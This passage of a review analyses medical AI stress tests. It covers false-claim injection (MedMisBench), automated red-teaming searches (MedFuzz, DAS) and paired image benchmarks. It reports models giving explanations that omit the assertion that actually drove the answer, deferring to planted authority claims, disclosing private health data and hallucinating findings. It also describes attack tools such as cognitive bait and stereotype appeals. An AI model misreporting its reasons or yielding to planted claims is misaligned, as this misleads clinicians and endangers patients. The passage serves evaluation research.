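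*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on 240 cases, 40 for each of six kinds of change. Four of the models, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, recognised urgency reliably. When a patient's everyday words, such as "I've been throwing up blood", replaced the medical term, each of these four kept its judgement in 37 of the 39 cases it had originally got right. A small Qwen3 model with medical fine-tuning changed its judgement in 10 of 34.

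Contradictions between the patient's account and the test results caused more trouble. Faced with them, GPT-5 reversed 27% of its correct judgements, Qwen3-Max 15%, Gemini 3 Pro 10% and DeepSeek 6%. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver disease caused by alcohol, but GPT-5 dropped the diagnosis after the patient firmly denied drinking. The researchers suspect that training models to be agreeable caused the reversals, but they didn't test this. The samples were also small. GPT-5's 27% represents nine cases, apparently out of 33, although the paper's text gives the total as 40.

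The results for emotional language are hard to interpret because of the way Shen and colleagues scored them. Their index is

recall × purity / log₁₀(tokens + 1),

where recall is the share of key facts that the model's answer includes, purity is the share of its extracted facts that match the answer key, and tokens measure the answer's length. Distress in the patient's story lowered GPT-5's score by 39% and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 40%. But length alone can have a large effect. An answer of 1,000 tokens scores a third lower than one of 100 tokens with the same facts, so a model that added some words of comfort would lose points without missing anything clinical.

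### False medical claims

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of false claims. It comes from a different group than PretexEval and has 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five sources, including MedQA and MedMCQA. For each wrong option, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a sentence that supported it. A model answered the original question, then answered it again with one of these sentences added.

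The main measure is the "attack success rate", or failure rate, which is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and then misses 30 of those 80, its failure rate is 37.5%. This differs from the fall in accuracy, because an added sentence can also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

| Model and reasoning setting | Original accuracy | Accuracy with a false claim | Failure rate |
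|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none | 74.9% | 47.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 81.3% | 53.0% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 70.3% | 43.2% | 42.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 75.6% | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 83.1% | 32.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 83.5% | 29.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal | 71.0% | 47.4% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, medium | 77.6% | 37.2% | 54.0% |

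Across these models and three open models, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the average failure rate was 51.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores on the original questions and the highest failure rates in the table.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly but made both Gemini models more susceptible. Part of Flash-Lite's increase could come from how susceptibility is measured, because the model got more of the original questions right with more reasoning, and those extra answers may have been less certain. But the extra reasoning also hurt its performance directly, lowering its accuracy on questions with a false claim by ten points. Perhaps the model used the extra reasoning to work out the consequences of the false claim instead of checking whether it was true.

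Some failures would have happened without any false claim, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) measured this for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. When they repeated questions with nothing added, 20.5% of the model's originally correct answers became wrong, but only 5.2% changed to the option that the false claim would have supported.

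A stricter measure therefore counts only switches to the option that the claim supports. Zhou and colleagues found an average failure rate of 45.4% by this measure. The rate for GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning falls only slightly, from 36.1% to 34.4%. For the medically tuned MedGemma 27B, it falls from 65.1% to 46.0%, so ordinary inconsistency may account for some of that model's failures.

### The source of the claim

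MedMisBench attributed each false claim to a patient, to an authority such as a guideline or discharge note, or to nobody in particular. The table gives the failure rates by source.

| Model and reasoning setting | Patient | Authority | No source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium | 6.0% | 47.1% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 12.1% | 49.6% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 13.9% | 94.1% | 84.6% |
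| Average of all 11 set-ups | 18.5% | 69.5% | 65.2% |

The choice of questions doesn't explain the differences between sources. Zhou and colleagues rotated the sources on a subset of 600 questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed far more often when the source was an authority (87.8%) than when it was a patient (15.7%).

This does not necessarily conflict with GPT-5's deference to the patient who denied drinking. That patient was reporting his own behaviour, which he would normally know best, whereas the patients in MedMisBench mostly offer medical opinions. A model can reasonably treat the two kinds of statement differently, though a denial of drinking should not outweigh strong laboratory evidence.

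Failure rates also varied with the content of the claim. They averaged 64.1% for invented exceptions, such as a false reason not to give a drug, and 60.9% for false numerical cutoffs, but only 20.9% for irrelevant clinical details. The paper concludes that false rules are the most dangerous, but the source of the claims seems to explain most of the difference. According to Linzmayer and Elhadad's counts for three of the five datasets, patients were the source of 83% of the irrelevant details and only 21% of the invented exceptions. If only the source mattered, the average rates in the table would predict failure rates of about 27% for irrelevant details and 58% for invented exceptions.

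### When believing a note is a mistake

A model should usually accept a clinician's note as true. A doctor who reads in a discharge letter that a patient reacted badly to penicillin doesn't ask for proof. Accepting a false statement is a fault only if the model could have recognized it as false from the rest of the case or from general medical knowledge.

Some of the sample sentences in MedMisBench meet this standard. One cites an absurd protocol that requires surgery to remove a blood clot for any pain in the upper right abdomen after an operation. Others are less clear. One says a recent injection of contrast dye caused a patient's kidney injury. Such dyes can injure the kidneys, and a model can't check whether the patient had the injection. Another cites a local protocol that requires a certain antibiotic before imaging, and a model doesn't have access to every hospital's rules.

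A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the questions. They judged the falsehood clear in 73% and the original answer still the best in 84%. As a rough calculation, if 27% of all the added claims were undetectable and every one of them misled the model, the average failure rate on the detectable claims would be (51.5 − 27)/73, or about 34%. For GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning, it would be about 12%, a third of the published rate.

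Even the 73% may be too high, because the reviewers saw the correct answer and a label for the kind of false claim to expect. Doctors who read the same sentences without this help would probably miss more of them. No doctors took the test, so there is no human failure rate for comparison.

A second version of the test gives better evidence that the models could recognise the falsehoods. It showed a statement for every option, true for the right one and false for the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning failed 8.0% of the time, compared with 65.0% when it saw a single false claim, and GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning failed 4.2% of the time. These two models could usually pick out the true statement when they could compare it with the false ones. MedGemma still failed 52.0% of the time.

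The panel also judged the models' answers, rating 34 of the 89 (38%) as wrong, influenced by the false claim, and potentially seriously harmful. The share fell to 20% when the researchers counted only answers that two reviewers independently rated this way. Neither figure is a rate for all answers, because the sample evidently consisted mostly of answers where the model had been misled. At least 75 of the 89 were wrong, far more than the models' overall failure rates would predict.

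### Why misleading context works

A misleading sentence can change a model's answer without making a medical argument. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared MedMisBench's false medical claims with bare assertions such as "The correct answer is D" on 8,627 of its questions. GPT-5.4 chose the targeted wrong option 5% of the time with nothing added, 21% with a false medical claim and 49% with a bare assertion. Two open models showed the same pattern.

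The effect of a bare assertion still depended on its source. It raised how often GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 points when it came from an authority, 53 points when it had no source and only 4 points when it came from the patient, so the model was evidently not just copying any letter it saw. The model may have taken an unattributed assertion as information from whoever wrote the question, and trusting that person is often reasonable. This makes the bare assertion a less convincing test of medical judgement than the false claim.

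The wording of the prompt also seems to matter a great deal. GPT-5.4's failure rate with false medical claims was 19.3% in this study, compared with about 37% for the same three question sets when calculated from MedMisBench's published figures. Both studies used medium reasoning but worded their prompts differently, so neither rate is a fixed property of the model.

A doctor reading the model's reply would often see no sign that the added statement had influenced it. In a subset of 1,153 questions, GPT-5.4's replies didn't mention the bare assertion 87% of the time and the false medical claim 52% of the time. Of the replies that didn't mention the assertion, 61% still chose the asserted option. The corresponding figure for false claims was 2%. GPT-5.4 rarely chose these options when nothing was added, so many of its explanations must have left out what determined the answer. This is more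 direct evidence that models misreport their reasons than the audit of written reasoning provided.

The researchers also looked for the point where the added sentence influences the reasoning. They took 40 chains of thought in which the small DeepSeek-R1 model had reached the wrong option without mentioning that sentence. They cut each chain at various points, attached the first part to the original question and had the model finish it 30 times. The wrong answer typically reached a 50% probability about a third of the way through the chain with false medical claims, and almost three-quarters of the way through with bare assertions. False claims may therefore distort the argument from early on, while bare assertions may mainly affect the conclusion. But the study did not compare these chains with ordinary ones, in which the model may also settle on an answer late.

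### Warnings and web searches

Zhou and colleagues tried two defences. The first, a warning that the added context might be false or misleading, lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate on 600 questions from 62.3% to 48.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 39.0% to 28.5%. It also lowered Gemini's accuracy on the original questions by almost four points, so the warning may have made the model discount some true statements.

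As a second defence, the researchers let the models search the web and check their sources, and tested this on 93 very hard questions. Without searching, Gemini 3.1 Pro no longer gave the right answer to 22 of the 27 questions it had answered correctly once it was shown a false claim. With searching, this happened on 5 of 31. The smaller Flash-Lite model still failed 41% of the time. Searching can expose a false guideline, but not a false entry in a patient's notes, such as a contrast injection that never happened.

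## Automated search for questions a model will get wrong

MedMisBench adds one prepared sentence to a question and records the result. A program can go further by reading the model's answer, rewriting the question and trying again until the model makes a mistake. This is an automated form of red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system fail. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025) used a manual approach, with 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals producing 376 different prompts. Software is much cheaper, at about $10 per 100 exam questions in one recent system. However, a search shows only whether it can find a rewrite that defeats the model, not how often rewrites do so.

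### MedFuzz

Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024), in *MedFuzz*, borrowed the idea from software testing, where "fuzzing" means feeding a program unexpected input to see what breaks it. Their method uses two models, a target and an attacker:

1. The target answers a MedQA question, writes out its reasoning and rates its confidence in each option from 1 to 5.
2. If the answer is right, the attacker, which knows the correct answer, reads the target's reasoning and ratings and adds details about the patient.
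3. The target answers the new version with no memory of the old one.
4. If the target is still right, the attacker analyses why its attempt failed and tries again, up to a set limit.

GPT-4 was always the attacker. Its instructions allowed it to appeal to stereotypes and medical misconceptions, but not to change the correct answer or add real evidence for a wrong one.

One question describes a six-year-old boy with sickle cell disease. The attacker added that his family was poor, that his parents believed in herbal remedies, and that they came from a region where haemoglobin C, another blood disorder, is more common. GPT-3.5 switched its answer to haemoglobin C. This was probably a real mistake, because the blood smear in the question still points to sickle cell disease. But the attacker was not supposed to add relevant evidence, and the parents' region of origin is relevant to diagnosing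 an inherited disorder. The question also refers to a picture of a haemoglobin test that the text doesn't include.

Accuracy fell most on the first attempt. According to Microsoft Research's article on the study, *MedFuzz*, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 74.4% after one attempt and 62.2% after four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 87.3% to 77.4% and 66.2% after the same numbers of attempts. The article describes both models as still comparable to people, although it gives a human average of 76.6%, which is higher than either model's accuracy after four attempts.

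Some of these successes may have had little to do with stereotypes. Ness and colleagues tested this on four successful rewrites that doctors on the team had selected. For each one, the attacker wrote 30 control versions with similar sentence structure but different content. Only one rewrite affected the target more than any of its 30 controls did. For each of the other three, at least three controls had as large an effect, so the change in wording alone may have been enough. The test can't show how common this is because it covered only four hand-picked cases.

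### Six ways to rewrite a question

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a more aggressive search called DAS, for "dynamic, automatic and systematic". *Nature Health* published the study in July 2026. OpenAI's o3 directs the search and chooses from six tools. The last column gives the researchers' own rating of how plausible each change is in practice.

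| Tool | What it does | Correct answer afterwards | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | Replaces the right option with "None of the options are correct" | The new option | Low |
| Question inversion | Asks which options are *not* the best answer | All the other options | Low |
| Choice expansion | Adds similar wrong options, for a total of eight or nine | Unchanged | Low |
| Narrative distraction | Adds an irrelevant remark | Unchanged | Medium |
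| Cognitive bait | Adds claims in favour of a wrong option, such as colleagues' opinions | Unchanged | High |
| Physiological impossibility | Makes a measurement impossible and adds an option saying the text contains false information | The added option | High |

The search lasts up to five rounds. It uses one or two tools at a time at first and can combine more in the last two rounds. Every rewrite starts from the original question so that errors don't build up. The o3 agent checks that the new version still has a well-defined correct answer, and the search stops as soon as the tested model answers incorrectly.

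Three of the six tools change the correct answer, so a model can fail by repeating its original answer.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave correct answers for four rounds to a question about why a man could catch gonorrhoea twice. The original answer was that the bacterium changes its surface proteins. In the fifth round, the search added a remark about a puppy's vaccinations and asked which options were *not* the best explanation. Claude correctly excluded the original answer, but its response counted as a failure because it listed only three of the four required options, omitting "lack of necessary vaccination".

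### Results for 16 models

The 16 models had a median accuracy of 86% on the unchanged MedQA questions. This fell to 80% when the researchers told the models that more than one option could be correct. The researchers kept this instruction for the rest of the test. For each model, they then ran the search on 100 questions it had originally answered correctly. The median failure rate was 94%.

The next table groups the models by failure rate. The figures come from o4-mini's published rate of 69% and the differences between models that the paper lists.

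| Failure rate | Models |
|---|---|
| 69% | o4-mini |
| 77–80% | o3, DeepSeek-R1 |
| 84–89% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3-mini, GPT-4o |
| 92–96% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 32B, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ 32B |
| 98–100% | DeepSeek-V3, MedGemma 27B, Gemma 3 27B, HuatuoGPT-o1 70B, Llama 4 Scout |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how current frontier models would do. The failure rates seem fairly stable across repeated searches. When the researchers ran the whole search three times on o3, the model failed on 77.3% of questions on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

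Two features of the set-up made the test harder. The models had to reply with letters only, so those without built-in reasoning had no room to work through a question. Telling the models that several options could be correct also lowered the scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 by more than 35% before the search began. Each model had apparently answered the 100 questions correctly under the normal instruction, so some of these three models' failures may have come from the new instruction alone.

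Question inversion was the most effective single tool, with an average failure rate of 60%. Pan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of surface-level pattern matching. However, the inverted questions are oddly worded. Taken literally, every option except the best one is "not the best explanation", but a reader might list only those that explain nothing. It would help to know how many doctors give the complete list. The paper calls cognitive bait highly effective on MedQA in its results section but ineffective in its discussion.

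The researchers also applied three of the tools to 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench. Doctors wrote checklists of what a good reply to each case should contain or avoid, and GPT-4.1 graded the replies against them. The attacker picked a checklist item that the model had satisfied and rewrote the user's message to make the model fail that item. The six best models failed more than 70% of the time.

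The study covered three other kinds of risk. Models disclosed private health information in 86% of the privacy scenarios. Their recommendations changed in 81% of tests for cognitive bias. The average hallucination rate was 74% according to the abstract, but about 67% according to the separate averages for proprietary and open models.

### Why 94% is not an everyday error rate

MCML, the Munich research centre where several of the researchers work, published an account of the study titled *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026). It calls high scores on medical exams "an illusion". The 94% figure can't support a claim that strong, because the search gave each model several chances to fail and a single failure was enough to count.

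Suppose a model has a 30% chance of failing on each rewrite of a question, independently of the others. The chance that it answers eight rewrites in a row correctly is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. A search that tries up to eight rewrites per question would therefore find an error on about 94% of questions, even though the model answers 70% of individual rewrites correctly.

DAS allowed only five tries, so each try would have to succeed about 43% of the time to produce a 94% failure rate, and about 21% of the time to produce o4-mini's 69%. These rates are still high for small changes to a question, but they are much lower than 94% and 69%. They also describe rewrites that an attacker chose to mislead the model, which is not how real patients choose their words.

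Real tries are not independent, so the success rate over several tries can be higher or lower than independence would predict. An attacker that learns from its failures becomes more effective with each round, which raises the rate. Some questions are also much easier to break than others, which lowers it. If the model failed 30% of questions after any rewrite and never failed the other 70%, eight tries would defeat it on just 30% of questions.

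The MedFuzz results suggest that some questions are easier to break than others. GPT-4 lost about 15% of its correct answers on the first attempt. If each later attempt had removed the same share of the remaining correct answers, its accuracy after four attempts would have been about 46%, but it was 62.2%. GPT-4 probably missed the easily broken questions first, leaving ones that were harder to break.

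Repeated tries also make it more likely that a model will get a question wrong through ordinary inconsistency. If 20.5% of correct answers become wrong on each repeat, as in Linzmayer and Elhadad's test of a small DeepSeek-R1 model, five independent repeats of an unchanged question would produce at least one wrong answer 68% of the time. Pan and colleagues reduced this problem by turning off the models' randomness where they could. But a harmless change of wording can also change the answer when a model is close to choosing a different one, and they did not run a control like the one in MedFuzz. Repeating the whole search shows that it reliably finds failures, but it doesn't show how many of those failures would also have occurred with harmless rewrites.

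### When the rewrite is at fault

A rewritten question may have a different correct answer from the one in the key, or more than one defensible answer. A few such questions have a limited effect on the score in a fixed test, but a search tends to find them, because it records a success and stops when a model gives a sensible answer that doesn't match a faulty key.

For example, suppose that 10% of rewrites are faulty and always count as failures, while the model fails on 10% of sound rewrites. Of 100 rewrites, 10 would produce false failures and 9 would produce real ones, so more than half of the recorded failures would be false. Over five rounds, the model would appear to fail on 65% of questions, compared with 41% if every rewrite were sound.

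Two physicians checked 100 DAS rewrites for each of three tools. They judged 96% of the inverted questions valid, along with 97% of those with impossible values and 86% of those with extra options. Each rewrite they checked used only one tool, whereas the later rounds often combined tools.

The paper treats answer negation as "effectively 100% valid" because it follows a fixed rule. This is probably too optimistic. In Bedi and colleagues' study, the clinician confirmed the new answer for only 68 of 100 questions after almost the same change.

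Telling models that several options may be correct can also make the answer key wrong, because exam writers choose distractors that are worse than the best answer but not necessarily false. One DAS example asks which immune signal makes antibodies switch type during asthma attacks. The search added that a cousin's favourite number was 13, to draw o3 towards the option "IL-13", which is marked wrong in the key. But IL-13 and IL-4, another option, both promote this switch, so a model told that several options may be correct could reasonably choose both.

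The HealthBench examples include both clear and doubtful failures. In one, a parent asked o3 to reformat a note about a child's ear infection and mentioned a neighbour's nephew who had pus draining from his ear. In the new note, o3 invented details of what the child's eardrum looked like, which is a serious error in a medical record.

In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro first told a user that 40 micrograms of vitamin D a day was probably safe. The search then added that a co-worker's aunt with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, had developed dangerously high calcium levels while taking the vitamin. Gemini explained the risk and advised seeing a doctor before starting that dose. Gemini failed because the checklist required it to call the dose adequate, although many doctors would accept its more cautious reply.

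### What each kind of test can tell a hospital

A fixed perturbation test makes the same kind of change to every question once and measures how often the model fails. A hospital can combine this average failure rate with its own records to estimate how many errors the model will miss. For example, if one record in 500 contains an impossible measurement and the model misses 40% of them, the hospital should expect about 8 missed errors per 10,000 records. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the test matches the hospital's records. A worst-case failure rate can't be used to make such an estimate.

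Two models with the same average score can have very different worst cases. Suppose model A fails on a random fifth of the rewrites of every question, while model B fails on every rewrite of a fifth of the questions and on no others. Both would fail 20% of the time in a fixed test, but a five-round search would find errors on 67% of questions for A and only 20% for B. This doesn't make B safer, because B would repeat its mistake however a question was worded, whereas asking A the same thing in several ways could expose its errors.

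A search is better than a fixed test at finding specific faults, including ones nobody thought to test for. A hospital could decide to check generated notes against the original message because of the invented eardrum findings, even without knowing how often such inventions occur. Worst-case results also matter when someone has a motive to mislead the model, such as a patient seeking a restricted drug. Since a search writes new questions on each run, developers can't train a model on the exact test, though they could still train it to handle the six tools.

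A hospital comparing models would benefit from seeing both average and worst-case accuracy, which *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, by Manczak, Lin and colleagues, reports separately. Failure rates for each round of the search would also help. In the DAS test, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 often failed on the first try, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 usually failed only after the search had changed strategy or combined tools.

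A low failure rate after a thorough search would be more informative than a high one, because it would suggest that ordinary changes of the same kind rarely make the model answer wrongly. The result would still apply only to changes the search could make. Ness and colleagues warn against using MedFuzz to prove that a model is safe for a particular clinical use.

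## Paired questions about medical images

Many benchmark questions about medical images have only two possible answers, so a model that learns nothing from the image can still get half of them right. ProbMed and MediConfusion, two benchmarks first released in 2024, address this by pairing questions. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

### How pair scoring works

One ProbMed image is a chest X-ray with thickening of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, in the upper and middle parts of both lungs. A model that always says "yes" would get these results:

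| Question | Correct answer | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there thickening in the upper and middle lung fields? | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Is there thickening in the lower lung fields? | No | Yes | Wrong |

A model that always answers "yes" gets one question in the pair right, so it scores 50% on single questions but 0% on pairs. Tossing a coin for each answer would also average 50% on single questions, but would get both answers right 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). The model therefore scores below chance on pairs, although its answers reflect no less knowledge than random guesses do.

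A model can score below chance on pairs while getting some information from the image. Suppose it says "yes" 95% of the time when a finding is present and 80% of the time when it is absent. Its accuracy on single questions is (95 + 20)/2, or 57.5%. If its two answers are independent, it gets only 0.95 × 0.20, or 19%, of pairs right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The low score does point to a real problem, because this model would report 80% of the absent findings it was asked about.

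### ProbMed

*Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProbMed, a set of questions about 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, with about nine questions per image. The easier questions ask what kind of scan it is and which organ it shows, and the harder ones ask whether a particular finding is present and where it is. For each true detail in an image, a program wrote a question with the answer "yes", then replaced the detail with a randomly chosen false one to make a question with the answer "no".

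The table shows pair scores for seven of the 12 models tested. CheXagent, LLaVA-Med and RadFM are medical models.

| Model | Type of scan | Findings | Position of findings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.03% | 29.30% | 24.06% | 55.60% |
| GPT-4V | 92.51% | 35.19% | 22.40% | 55.28% |
| Gemini Pro | 96.47% | 27.93% | 18.44% | 55.08% |
| RadFM | 83.72% | 23.05% | 9.10% | 41.00% |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 56.14% | 21.91% | 11.65% | 40.19% |
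| CheXagent | 37.25% | 28.52% | 7.48% | 30.61% |
| LLaVA v1 | 25.30% | 0.35% | 0.14% | 19.30% |
| Chance | 25.00% | 35.67% | 36.48% | 32.13% |

Chance is above 25% for questions about findings and positions, presumably because some of them aren't paired. All 12 models scored below chance on both types, though GPT-4V was only barely below on findings. The paper's title doesn't fit the overall scores, where seven of the 12 models beat chance.

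LLaVA v1, a small general-purpose model, scored very close to the worked example. On questions about the position of findings in chest X-rays, it got 50.05% of single questions right and 0.11% of pairs.

Only some of the models leaned towards answering "yes". About 77% of Gemini Pro's errors on position came from accepting a false position, but just over half of GPT-4V's errors on findings came from denying a finding that was present.

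Yan and colleagues emphasise that every model's score fell by 20 points or more when both answers had to be right. Some fall is unavoidable, as with the joint scores for text facts in PretexEval. In a smaller test, medical experts wrote partners for 118 questions from VQA-RAD. GPT-4o scored 69.91% on single questions and 55.08% on pairs. Independent errors would have left it with at most 0.6991², or about 49%, on pairs, so its score fell less than independent errors would predict. An early version of LLaVA-Med fell from 43.22% to 3.38%, when independent errors could have left it with up to 19%, which is a much clearer sign that it gave the same answer regardless of the question.

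A false detail chosen at random could be true, because the caption of a medical image may mention only one of several abnormalities. Two medical experts checked 1,090 questions and found 97.79% of the answers correct. If each error fell in a different pair, a perfect model would be marked wrong on about 4% of pairs, which is far too few to explain the results.

### MediConfusion

ProbMed asks two questions about one image. Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2024), in *MediConfusion*, instead ask one question about two images. They wanted to know whether models fail because their image encoders, which turn each image into an embedding, give different images nearly the same numbers. They built the test in four steps:

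1. They drew random pairs from about 80,000 published radiology images and compared each pair's embeddings from two encoders.
2. They kept pairs that BiomedCLIP, a medical encoder, rated as very similar (at least 0.9, where 1 is identical) and DINOv2, a general encoder that captures visual detail, rated as less similar (at most 0.75).
3. GPT-4 read the two captions and wrote a question with two options, such that one option was right for the first image and the other for the second.
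4. A radiologist corrected the wording and rejected faulty or irrelevant questions, which left 176 pairs.

Sepehri and colleagues describe the images in each pair as clearly distinct to medical experts, but DINOv2 selected the pairs, and the paper reports no radiologist scores on the test. The radiologist did check that each question could be answered from the image alone.

A model that ignores the images chooses the same option twice, which earns 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs. The researchers tried up to four ways of extracting an answer from each model and reported the best result for each model.

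| Model | Pairs | Single questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.55% | 61.93% |
| o1 | 21.59% | 57.95% |
| GPT-4o | 18.75% | 56.25% |
| LLaVA | 9.09% | 51.70% |
| RadFM (medical) | 5.68% | 50.28% |
| Med-Flamingo (medical) | 4.55% | 51.99% |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 1.14% | 49.72% |
| Chance | 25.00% | 50.00% |

The abstract says that every model scored below random guessing, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 29.55% on pairs, slightly above chance. With only 176 pairs, guessing alone could easily produce that score. Its score on single questions is much harder to explain by luck.

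GPT-4o also got some information from the images. Its percentages work out to 33 pairs with both answers right, 11 with both wrong and 132 with the same option chosen twice. When it gave different answers, it matched them to the correct images 33 times out of 44, compared with 22 expected by chance. Its main problem was that it rarely distinguished between the two images.

The three medical models did worst, even though the images and captions were in their training data. LLaVA-Med got both answers right for two of the 176 pairs. None of the three could consistently answer a question when the answer was written on the image, although the general LLaVA model could. Sepehri and colleagues suspect that the medical models can't read text in images.

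The selection process targeted cases likely to cause failures, as the automated searches for difficult questions did, so these scores are not error rates for ordinary radiology. The selected cases may also have been especially difficult for LLaVA-Med, which uses BiomedCLIP according to the paper. But RadFM has a different kind of encoder and still scored far below chance, so the choice of encoder can't fully explain the low scores.

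### Later scores on the two tests

Both sets of results are now mainly of historical interest. In May 2026, the leaderboard on the benchmark's official code page, UCSB-AI's *ProbMed*, still listed no models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it doesn't show how current frontier models would do.

The later results for MediConfusion also come from older models. In *DoubleTake*, Patel and Patel (2026) gave models three reference images to compare with the one in question. They reported a pair score of 43.75% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Most of the improvement came from a final step that used both images of a pair together, usually because the model had given the same answer for both. Without that step, the score was 27.84%, close to chance. A doctor with one patient's scan has no matching image to submit, so the lower score is the better guide to practical use.

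The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The paper's starting scores for Gemini 2.0 Pro are the same as those Sepehri and colleagues published for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Patel and Patel may have copied them, in which case they compared two different models. They also describe the paired images as visually similar, but Sepehri and colleagues chose them to look different, which makes confusing them a less understandable mistake.

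Newer models still report findings that aren't there. *HalluCXR* (2026) used a keyword search to detect false statements about chest X-rays and found hallucination rates of about 71% for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. But this was not a paired test, so the figures can't be compared with ProbMed's.

### Reversing the options

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, April 2026) compared two medically tuned models, MedGemma 4B and LLaVA-Med 7B, with their general counterparts, Gemma 3 4B and LLaVA 7B. The study tested whether the models could detect brain tumours on MRI scans, pneumonia on chest X-rays, skin cancer in photographs taken through a skin microscope, and breast cancer on tissue slides. Each task had 50 images with the disease and 50 without.

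The researchers asked about each image in six ways. Two of these differed only in the order of the options, which was either "A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia" or the reverse. The table shows how many of the 100 images each model got right when it had to answer in one word.

| Model | Tumour, disease as A | Tumour, disease as B | Pneumonia, disease as A | Pneumonia, disease as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
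| Gemma | 62 | 50 | 56 | 52 |
| MedGemma | 90 | 78 | 56 | 75 |
| LLaVA | 60 | 85 | 50 | 60 |
| LLaVA-Med | 51 | 77 | 50 | 50 |

The paper describes swings of up to 20 points, based on MedGemma's pneumonia results, but its appendix contains larger ones, including a 26-point change for LLaVA-Med on brain tumours. Random variation between runs can't explain these changes, because the researchers used the same images each time and turned off the models' randomness.

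The effect on patients would be larger than the accuracy figures suggest. The published scores imply that MedGemma detected 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases when pneumonia was option A and 25 when it was option B, with no false alarms either time. LLaVA-Med detected 1 of the 50 brain tumours when the tumour was option A and about 46 when it was option B, though with around 19 false alarms in the second case. In seven of the eight comparisons, the models diagnosed the disease more often when it was option B, so they seem to have favoured the second option.

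LLaVA-Med scored a steady 50% on pneumonia because it gave every X-ray the same answer to any given question. Its other scores show that it called every X-ray free of pneumonia when given the two options, in either order, and diseased when asked the other four questions, such as "Is this image abnormal?" The steady score is therefore not a sign of robustness, since the model's answer reversed for all 100 patients between the two sets of questions. If the researchers had paired each diseased image with a healthy one, it would have scored 0% every time.

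Some other differences between prompts are less worrying. When the researchers removed the instruction to answer in one word, MedGemma's average accuracy across all tasks and questions fell from 68% to 36%. However, the share of replies with no clear diagnosis rose from 1% to 38%, and a cautious reply may be better than a guess. "Is this image abnormal?" is also a different question from "Does this image contain pneumonia?", even though they have the same answer in this dataset. Reversing the options is a fairer test because it doesn't change the question's meaning.

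### Whether the encoder is to blame

If an encoder discards the visible signs of a disease, later reasoning can't recover them. *MediConfusion* was designed around this possibility. *MedPMC* (2026) offers some support for it, because LLaVA-Med scored substantially higher on two image benchmarks with an added encoder trained on better medical data.

Other results suggest that models sometimes fail to use information they already have. Yan and colleagues asked models to describe an image before answering the question. This raised LLaVA-Med v1.5's overall ProbMed score from 40.19% to 54.55%, with no change to its encoder. Descriptions written by GPT-4o also helped the open models, which the researchers took as evidence that those models understand images poorly.

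McLaughlin and colleagues had their four models describe each image, then asked GPT-5.1 for a diagnosis based only on the description. Results improved for pneumonia and skin cancer but stayed near chance for breast cancer. They also measured how well the encoders separated diseased images from healthy ones, on a scale where 1 means distinct groups and 0 means overlap. Brain scans averaged 0.10 and chest X-rays 0.026. Low scores don't prove that an encoder has lost the relevant information, since a model might still use a difference too subtle to form separate groups. The evidence points to weaknesses in both the encoders and the later processing, and how much each contributes probably varies by disease.

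### Medical specialisation and reliability

Medical training can make a model more accurate on material like its training data. CheXagent, trained only on chest X-rays, had the best ProbMed score for findings on chest X-rays, at 42.75% (chance was 37.59%), but it got only 9.38% of their positions right. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that medical models generally beat general ones on familiar types of image, although light fine-tuning greatly improved the general models too. On text tasks, *Medmarks* (2026) found medically tuned models outperformed their general counterparts.

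Medical training doesn't consistently improve accuracy. In the April 2026 study, MedGemma's average accuracy with one-word answers was 68%, compared with 45% for Gemma, but Gemma gave no clear diagnosis 22% of the time. LLaVA-Med averaged 52%, below LLaVA's 58%. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) tested whether four medical image models, including LLaVA-Med, understood images together with their captions. The models scored between 49% and 61%, compared with 50% for chance.

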